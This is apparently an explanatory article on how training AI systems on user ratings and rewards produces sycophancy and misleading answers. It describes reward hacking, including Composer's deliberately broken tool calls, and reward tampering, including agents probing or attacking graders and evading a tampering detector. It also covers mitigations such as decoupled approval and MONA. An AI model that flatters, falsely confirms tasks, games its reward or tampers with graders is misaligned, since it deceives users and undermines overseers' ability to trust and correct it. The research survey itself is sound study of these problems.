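An immediate rating in this experiment would have rewarded the chatbot that made people less willing to reconcile. It is less certain that this chatbot was worse for them, because nobody checked who was at fault in the 800 private conflicts, and some of those people presumably had nothing to apologise for. The study also included only participants in the United States, and it compared only agreement with disagreement, since readers often took neutral replies as support. The Reddit cases are firmer evidence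 that models agree with users too much, because many people had judged each case, though Reddit has its own norms.

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used RLHF and measured misleading language before and after training. The share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a shopping test, the trained model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This agrees with the results from the simulated television shop.

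### Did training make raters worse at spotting errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known and most disputed experiment with real raters. People judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known right answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program. The rater could run it and had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgements.

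They trained the question-answering model in two ways, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a general reward model built from the public's votes between chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

| | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
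|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. They checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that often passed every test the rater thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its errors were easier to spot.

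Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they found that the training program had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

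They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the newer model, or the instructions that came with it, seems to explain part of the difference.

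Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that many developers cut long texts and that real raters don't have time to check a long document either. The second point is fair, but it means the experiment covers only raters who cannot check, rather than RLHF in general.

In terms of the model above, the reward had no connection with V, so all the training went into A. When Chandna and colleagues restored the connection, being right became the easiest way to score well. Together, the two results suggest that training on approval teaches persuasion when nobody can check the answer, but can teach accuracy when somebody can. The question-answering figures probably overestimate what a competent developer would see. The programming figures are more reliable. The training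 program cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that task or repeat any of the tests with human raters.

### Training on users' thumbs

Chandna and colleagues accept that ratings can teach a system to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped lead the most detailed study of the problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models, because testing some of these situations on real people would have been unethical.

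The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that Meta had already trained to be safe. They trained it on the simulated users' ratings in repeated rounds, using four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouragement, sometimes with practical tips |
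| Booking | A request for a flight or other booking, which fails because of a software error | False confirmations, stalling or talking the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Replies that left out the drawbacks and made the user more likely to try it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Strong agreement, however extreme the opinion |

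The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model at first behaved almost entirely properly in most settings. The booking case shows why most clearly. The user cannot see the assistant's attempt to book or the error that came back. An assistant that admits the error tends to get a bad rating, while one that says the flight is booked pleases the user, who rates the conversation before going to the airport. The model thus learns, from ratings alone, what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

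Not every user in the therapy setting would realistically approve of being encouraged to take drugs, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The others gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

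This doesn't require scheming either, because the user's description is part of what the policy responds to. Encouraging everybody would lose the approval of 98% of users, and encouraging nobody would lose the approval of the other 2%, so treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. It also makes the harm hard to find, because a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see about two with gameable users and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

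Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. They compare this to people who find reasons for what they already want to do. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it isn't conclusive evidence of whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

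### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers tried two common safeguards. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

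The second attempted fix was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the problematic ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations. The assistant then learned to discourage the user from booking at all, using remarks the filter missed, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

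This kind of filter removes the harmful replies it can recognise, but the model is still rewarded for the others. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter could usually recognise a harmful reply, yet a model trained only on borderline conversations that had passed the filter still learned to produce harmful replies. Filtering also doesn't supply good examples, because an assistant that honestly says the booking software is broken still gets a thumbs-down.

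### How far the objections go

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and so decided in advance that harmful replies would earn approval. Their study therefore doesn't estimate how often real people reward harm. They admit that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic, because the simulated user always enjoyed the harmful choice. But they did not build in how readily a safety-trained model would learn the behaviour, or that it would single out a small minority. The 2% result also makes the limitation less serious, since it requires only that a few people reward bad advice. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with real people support the milder claim that users reward flattery and taking their side, but are not evidence that users reward encouragement to take drugs.

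The models were also small. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but even those are small beside today's leading systems. A stronger model might be harder to push into bad behaviour because it rarely behaves badly to begin with, and by Shapira and colleagues' formula, training would then have little to amplify. But it could also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. These experiments are good evidence of the direction of the pressure, but poor evidence of how badly a current model would behave. The pressure also exists outside simulations, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

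A better objection is that a developer need not train on ratings alone. Suppose a second grader measures true value perfectly and the developer adds its score to the rating, so the reward becomes 2V + A. In the earlier example with a correlation of −0.6, choosing the best of 16 replies now raises value by 0.8 instead of lowering it by 0.2. Appearance still rises, but by 1.6 instead of 3.1. Adding even one good independent measurement can therefore make harmful training useful, which weakens any prediction that products trained partly on ratings must get worse.

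The remedy depends on having something to measure besides ratings. Tests can show whether a program works, and an airline's records can show whether a booking exists. No such record shows whether the user should apologise to Dana, so ratings will have the most influence on the kind of question where Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer to hear they are right. The second measurement also has to cover the situations in which ratings are misleading. The safe examples in Williams and colleagues' experiment came from general collections, which may be why they did so little to improve the therapy conversations.

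Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. This penalty does not remove sycophancy the model already had, and the developer still needs a way to identify when the user is wrong.

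## What happened when products learned from user reactions

Experiments with simulated users can show that a chatbot learns to please whoever rates it, but not how much real customers reward it for doing so. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described training a product on its users' reactions. In all three cases, users reacted well to the result, but the product also learned behaviour the company did not want.

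### Meta and the heart button

Meta first looked for a reaction to train on that was associated with people coming back, and it chose hearts. It had checked whether newcomers to the Meta AI chatbot were still using it in their second week. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the odds of staying were 8% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that a user gave a heart. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

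This is fairly weak support for hearts as a measure of satisfaction. People who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference, since users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

Meta's reward model predicts the chance that a user will react with a heart. Meta used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts.

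Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also had a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both based on paid annotators' judgements. In a live test, users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
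| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the margin of error is wide even with a million prompts. The moderate version's true gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

Only the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores matters, so Meta's figures of 4% and 16% for the loss of helpfulness mean little. A gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

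The models learned the "bye" habit from the data. Users tend to give hearts to farewells, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. In one of Meta's sample conversations, a trained model answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. In another, a user types gibberish and the aggressive version says goodbye repeatedly. Meta reports visible gaming only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

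The word "bye" probably explains little of the gain. The aggressive version wrote about 20,800 more "bye" replies per million than the baseline. If each had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of the usual 0.1%, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. On that assumption, banning the word would have preserved more than 90% of the gain and left its other causes in place.

Most of the remaining increase in hearts probably came from tone. The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may well have been better off with a warmer chatbot. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

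It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Meta tried using a safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but this barely helped. Meta then put the examples back and relied on the separate safety reward, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two general problems with this kind of data. It contains no definite negatives, and some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For example, a user is more likely to react with a heart to a farewell than to a correct tax calculation.

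Meta's researchers found these side effects by reading replies, counting particular words and measuring tone with a separate program. They concluded that the moderate weight was a better balance. They suggested that future training reward hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. This should still allow "bye" at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to "hello".

### OpenAI and the thumbs in GPT-4o

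OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory, and used more recent training data. OpenAI did not say how much weight the ratings had.

The new version flattered users. More seriously, OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

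Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

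OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, so a good trial result partly confirmed that the training had worked.

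*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller and more cautious account on 2 May, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

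A small calculation shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering reply and users' thumbs add two. With 80% of the weight on the main reward, flattery earns

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4,

so training discourages it. Now suppose that each of two changes moves 10% of the weight from the main reward to users' reactions. Either one alone brings the total to −0.1, and training still discourages flattery. With both, the weight on the main reward is 60% and flattery earns +0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no results for the same update without the thumbs, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem they caused.

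After the episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block the launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to feedback from hands-on testers and to let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The change should help with advice that users come to regret. It may do less about flattery, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side.

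### Cursor and the code that users keep

SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the product is now called Grok Build.

Cursor first used its customers' reactions to train Tab, its edit-suggestion feature. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of accepted and rejected suggestions to learn from. Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while dismissing far fewer. This is the clearest success of the cases here, partly because a Tab suggestion is usually short enough to read before accepting it.

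Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to judge because it changes files itself. Each five-hour round of training draws on billions of tokens from people's use of the current version. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs tests to make sure it is not clearly worse.

In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the edits from Cursor's agent and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish how it weighted the parts of its reward, but the first two measures are presumably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check would be.

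Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The first used tool calls, the formatted requests an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so meant it never received a negative reward.

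Training can encourage a response it ignores, because making one response less likely makes the others more likely. Suppose that on a very hard task the agent makes a real attempt 90% of the time and sends a broken call 10% of the time. Real attempts usually fail and get bad ratings. If each round of bad ratings halves their odds relative to broken calls, the ratio falls from 90:10 to about 2.8:10 after five rounds. The agent then sends a broken call 78% of the time, although nobody rewarded one. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

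Composer's second trick was to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. It learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, and any one of these questions might have seemed sensible to the user. But because of a quirk in the reward, the agent always gained by asking, and without a change it would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its monitoring and changed the reward.

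### Are real users harder to fool?

Cursor admits that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, since every step from collecting the data to computing the reward can have a flaw. But Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are "less forgiving". If the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the product. Cursor can also treat each exploit as a bug report and use it to fix the reward.

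Nie and colleagues released a series of models for the chat characters on Meta's apps, training them mainly against a reward model that predicts annotators' preferences. Version 12 exploited that reward model. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, when successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. But in a week-long live test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. The new version had also started using emojis heavily.

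Another warning was available before the live test. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models as a danger sign and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

The same team was wary of using reactions as a direct reward. It tried models that predict hearts, thumbs and written feedback, but used only two, one predicting a thumbs-up and the other predicting whether the user would continue the conversation. It used these only to help choose example replies for training. The team found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering and considers their use in reinforcement learning an open problem.

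Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, went further than Cursor in learning from user reactions. Its *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a recommendation system trained only against a reward model can learn to exploit that model's biases, so the company added rewards based on what viewers actually did. It had to correct for video length, because people spend longer on longer videos whether or not they are better. Time spent in its two apps rose by 0.467% and 0.741%.

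Users also know things that automated graders miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared answers a model revised with and without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem significantly more often, yet AI judges frequently preferred the worse revisions. A developer relying on these judges could wrongly conclude that the feedback was useless.

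Real users' reactions can expose a reward model that predicts them badly, but they help much less when the prediction is right and the reaction is a poor guide to users' interests. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions seems to have stayed accurate even after Meta trained the chatbot against it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version of the chatbot and 33% for the aggressive one, which fits the 9.7% and 28% gains in hearts from real users within their margins of error. The chatbot earned more hearts but became less helpful, and users' reactions could not contradict the reward because the reward was based on those reactions.

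Cursor's argument depends on its condition that the reward captures what users want. If that condition holds, the argument is true almost by definition, but the main question is whether it holds. Kuaishou's result leaves the same question open, since people can spend more time in an app without being glad of it afterwards.

A bug report also depends on somebody noticing the bug. Cursor noticed the problem with clarifying questions from a chart of how often the agent edited code. Meta's staff found the farewells by reading and counting, and OpenAI's testers had misgivings about GPT-4o while its trial users still approved of it. Each of these warnings came from outside the reward, and developers can look for such warnings in simulations too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the main training takes place in simulated coding sessions, where staff watch for odd behaviour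 and add rewards to correct it. For example, they caught the model leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor also found unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic tasks. Simulations do produce exploits, but an exploit that staff catch there has not harmed any customers.

The GPT-4o case partly supports Cursor's argument. OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within two days of releasing the new version to everyone, after a small trial had missed it. But the flattery was blatant, and by then a very large number of people had seen it. Milder flattery might have kept earning thumbs-up for months. Complaints are an even weaker safeguard when a model misbehaves only with the few people who reward it, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did.

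Harms that users cannot see are the hardest case for the argument. Suppose programmers keep 80 of every 100 edits that an agent makes carefully. They would keep 90 of every 100 quick edits if they never found anything wrong, but 20 of those 90 contain a security hole, and they remove any hole they find. If they find a fraction q of the holes before Cursor records the rating, they keep

90 − 20q

of the quick edits. That is fewer than 80 only if q is greater than one half. Programmers who spot a quarter of the holes will keep 85 quick edits, so training will make quick edits more common and Cursor's figure for edits kept will go up. Every 100 quick edits will also leave 15 security holes in somebody's software.

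For most Composer tasks, feedback arrives within an hour, which is long enough to discover that a program crashes but often too short to discover that it is insecure. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help when the result visibly fails. A hindsight rating would help more if it came after a security hole had caused trouble, but that might take years. Running a security scanner on the code and including its findings in the reward would be quicker, and would catch the holes the scanner can detect.

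## Keeping the system away from its own ratings

Ratings, like a security scanner's findings, improve an agent's training only if the agent cannot alter them. Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with how it is produced, recorded or computed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from exploiting a badly chosen reward. Meta's chatbot earned hearts by saying goodbye, which gamed the reward but was not tampering, because users really did give those hearts. Composer's broken tool calls come closer to tampering, because they kept failures out of the training data.

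Suppose a user would give the email assistant a thumbs-down for a curt message. The assistant could interfere at three points before that rating affects its training. It could change what the user believes or wants, perhaps by persuading them that curt messages are more professional. It could change the log to show a thumbs-up. Or it could change the code that turns a thumbs-down into −1. Altering the log or the code is tampering, which a developer can forbid outright, but changing the user's mind can look like ordinary conversation.

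### When a system has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. For the email assistant, the intended route runs

email → result → user's rating → stored record → reward.

Tampering adds a shortcut arrow from the assistant's action to the user's beliefs and wishes, which affect the rating. It also adds arrows from the action directly to the stored record and to the code that computes the reward.

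A system can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the system's action to its reward. All three targets lie on such a path, and so does the result of the email, which is why the assistant has a reason to write good emails.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that the system needs both the ability to influence something and a motive, meaning that doing so would raise its reward. If the code already gave every email the top score, the system would gain nothing by changing it. A missing path is more informative because it rules out the incentive however capable the system becomes.

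Access controls prevent the system from affecting the log and the code for as long as the controls hold. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as systems improve, so they look for ways to change what the system tries to maximize.

Their running example is a simple game. The user wants an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent meets the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function. An ordinary reward maximizer changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

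Suppose the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a later function that gives higher rewards. It still avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it foresees that a correction will change its later behaviour. But if it plans as though its current function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the function. The user then corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

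Another design treats ratings as evidence of what the user wants, rather than as the thing to maximize. The assistant gains nothing by forging a thumbs-up, because a forged rating is not evidence about the user. It still has an incentive to seek better evidence, which is usually desirable but could lead it to interrogate the user. The developer must also specify how ratings relate to what the user wants, because the assistant can't observe that directly. If the specification is wrong, the assistant may ignore a valid correction.

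### What models have done

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises the best-known experiment on tampering by language models, which Denison and colleagues ran. They trained a model on a series of tasks that each rewarded some form of cheating, starting with echoing a user's political views and moving on to disguising unfinished work. Finally, they gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, though they had not trained it to change that code.

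It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A comparison model that had not been through the series never tried in 100,000 trials. Training the model out of sycophancy substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding standard training in being helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference.

The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space for planning, so the result shows that such a spread is possible but not how often it happens. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the finding striking but notes that these conditions may not arise naturally. The early sycophancy task imitated a familiar weakness of human raters, but a program produced the reward that the model changed.

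Anthropic's November 2025 study was more realistic. Its researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, which grade work automatically. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, learning to trick the reward system also led the model to deceive and sabotage, and strictly forbidding the tricks made this worse. One likely reason is that a model rewarded for doing what its instructions prohibit also learns to ignore instructions.

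In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model without the hints, in 80 of Anthropic's production environments they knew had loopholes. The model became willing to tamper with its own reward function, and in simulations it attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

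The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they got their answers in the intended way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built that check. Keeping a grader's details private therefore did not protect it here, and uncertainty about the scoring gave the agents something to investigate.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents wanted this knowledge so they could trick or tamper with the scorer, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, so the finding about motive is a well-informed judgement rather than a measurement.

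Programs did the grading in all these cases, so none of them shows a model altering a person's rating. A chatbot that can only write replies usually can't reach the log of its ratings, but an agent with wide access to its developer's computers may be able to. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, but says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

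### Rating an action the system did not take

A different approach is to let the system tamper but make sure that training doesn't reward it for doing so. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from a personal assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are. Such an assistant might learn to change its users so that they are easier to satisfy. The remedy they propose, decoupled approval, works like this:

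1. The system draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It separately draws another action from the same policy, for the same situation.
3. A person rates how good the action from step 2 would be.
4. Training makes that action more or less likely, according to the rating. The action from step 1 gets no credit or blame.

Suppose the email assistant half the time writes a polite email, which the user honestly rates +1, and half the time tampers with the record, which the user honestly rates −1. Tampering makes the next rating to arrive look 10 points higher. If the user rates the action the assistant has just taken, writing earns 1 and tampering earns −1 + 10 = 9, so training favours tampering.

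With decoupled approval there are four equally likely combinations:

| Action carried out | Recorded rating of writing | Recorded rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 1 | −1 |
| Tamper | 11 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Tampering inflates both columns by the same amount, because the assistant's choice is unrelated to which action the user rates. Writing keeps the two-point lead it has in the honest ratings, so training makes writing more likely.

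The same holds at any rate of tampering. If the assistant tampers with probability q, the average recorded rating of an action is

honest rating + 10q.

Training depends only on the differences between actions, so the 10q cancels out. Uesato and colleagues prove that training on the corrupted ratings then changes the policy, on average, exactly as training on uncorrupted ratings would.

Requiring approval before every action gives similar protection, since the person answers before the action can corrupt anything. But the system then has to wait for each answer, whereas decoupled approval lets people rate in their own time.

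### How well decoupling worked

The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback passed through objects in that world, which the agent could disturb. These are the results for the main comparison:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
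| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to that level. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

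Most of the improvement came from rating the action just taken, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% even without decoupling. This worked because the approval accounted for an action's long-term value and training ignored all later feedback. These agents still tampered when an opportunity lay on their way to the apples, but they did not seek one out.

The penalty failed even though the detector was accurate at first. The detector caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The Atari agent got past the Blocker in a similar way. A detector is more useful for deciding whether to release a system, as long as the system has not been trained against it.

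In this experiment, a program with access to the true rewards supplied the approval in place of human raters, and the agents went through about 100 million steps. Real raters would be less accurate and far more expensive. Their job would also be harder, because they would have to imagine the consequences of actions that never happened. To protect an email assistant this way, a developer would need people to judge emails it might have sent, not just give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the ones it did send.

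The proof also assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it specifically raises its own rating.

Persuasion can work this way. Suppose the assistant can send either a polite email, which the user rates +1, or a curt one with a note arguing that curt emails are best. Without the note the user would rate the curt email −1, but a user who has just read it rates curt emails 10 points higher and polite ones as before. If the assistant sends the note with probability q, the average ratings are

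polite: 1

curt with note: −1 + 10q.

Decoupled approval favours the curt email once q is above 20%. Below that, it makes the curt email rarer, whereas ordinary training would favour it from the start. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. But a user who has changed their mind may keep the new opinion for months, so even an occasional note could affect a large share of later ratings.

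### Judging each step before its outcome

Tampering can also take several steps. Suppose the email assistant sets up a filter that hides complaints from the user, and later sends careless emails that get good ratings because no complaints appear. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that at least two of the steps are necessary for it to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it by giving earlier actions credit for later rewards, so the good ratings also make the assistant more likely to set up filters.

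MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the assistant as follows:

1. The assistant takes one step, such as creating the filter.
2. An overseer judges how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what comes of it.
3. Training rewards the step with this judgement, plus any reward the step earns immediately.
4. The assistant takes its next step, which earns its own reward and adds nothing to the reward for the filter.

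If the overseer sees no benefit in the filter, it gets no approval, even if they don't realise that it is a trick. The later ratings cannot make up for the missing approval.

TAMER also ignored later ratings, but in MONA this is a safety measure. Judging each step before its outcome prevents the assistant from earning approval by arranging a favourable-looking outcome later.

### Three tests of MONA

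Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings built to make cheating possible, all with automatic feedback. In the two settings that used language models, both methods used the same step-by-step rewards.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when the program passed them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

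The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training could improve it. They think this subtly affected its learning, so the size of the difference may not be the same in normal training.

Another model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. Changing only the nationality on an application then made its decisions much worse. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and the same change made no difference to its decisions.

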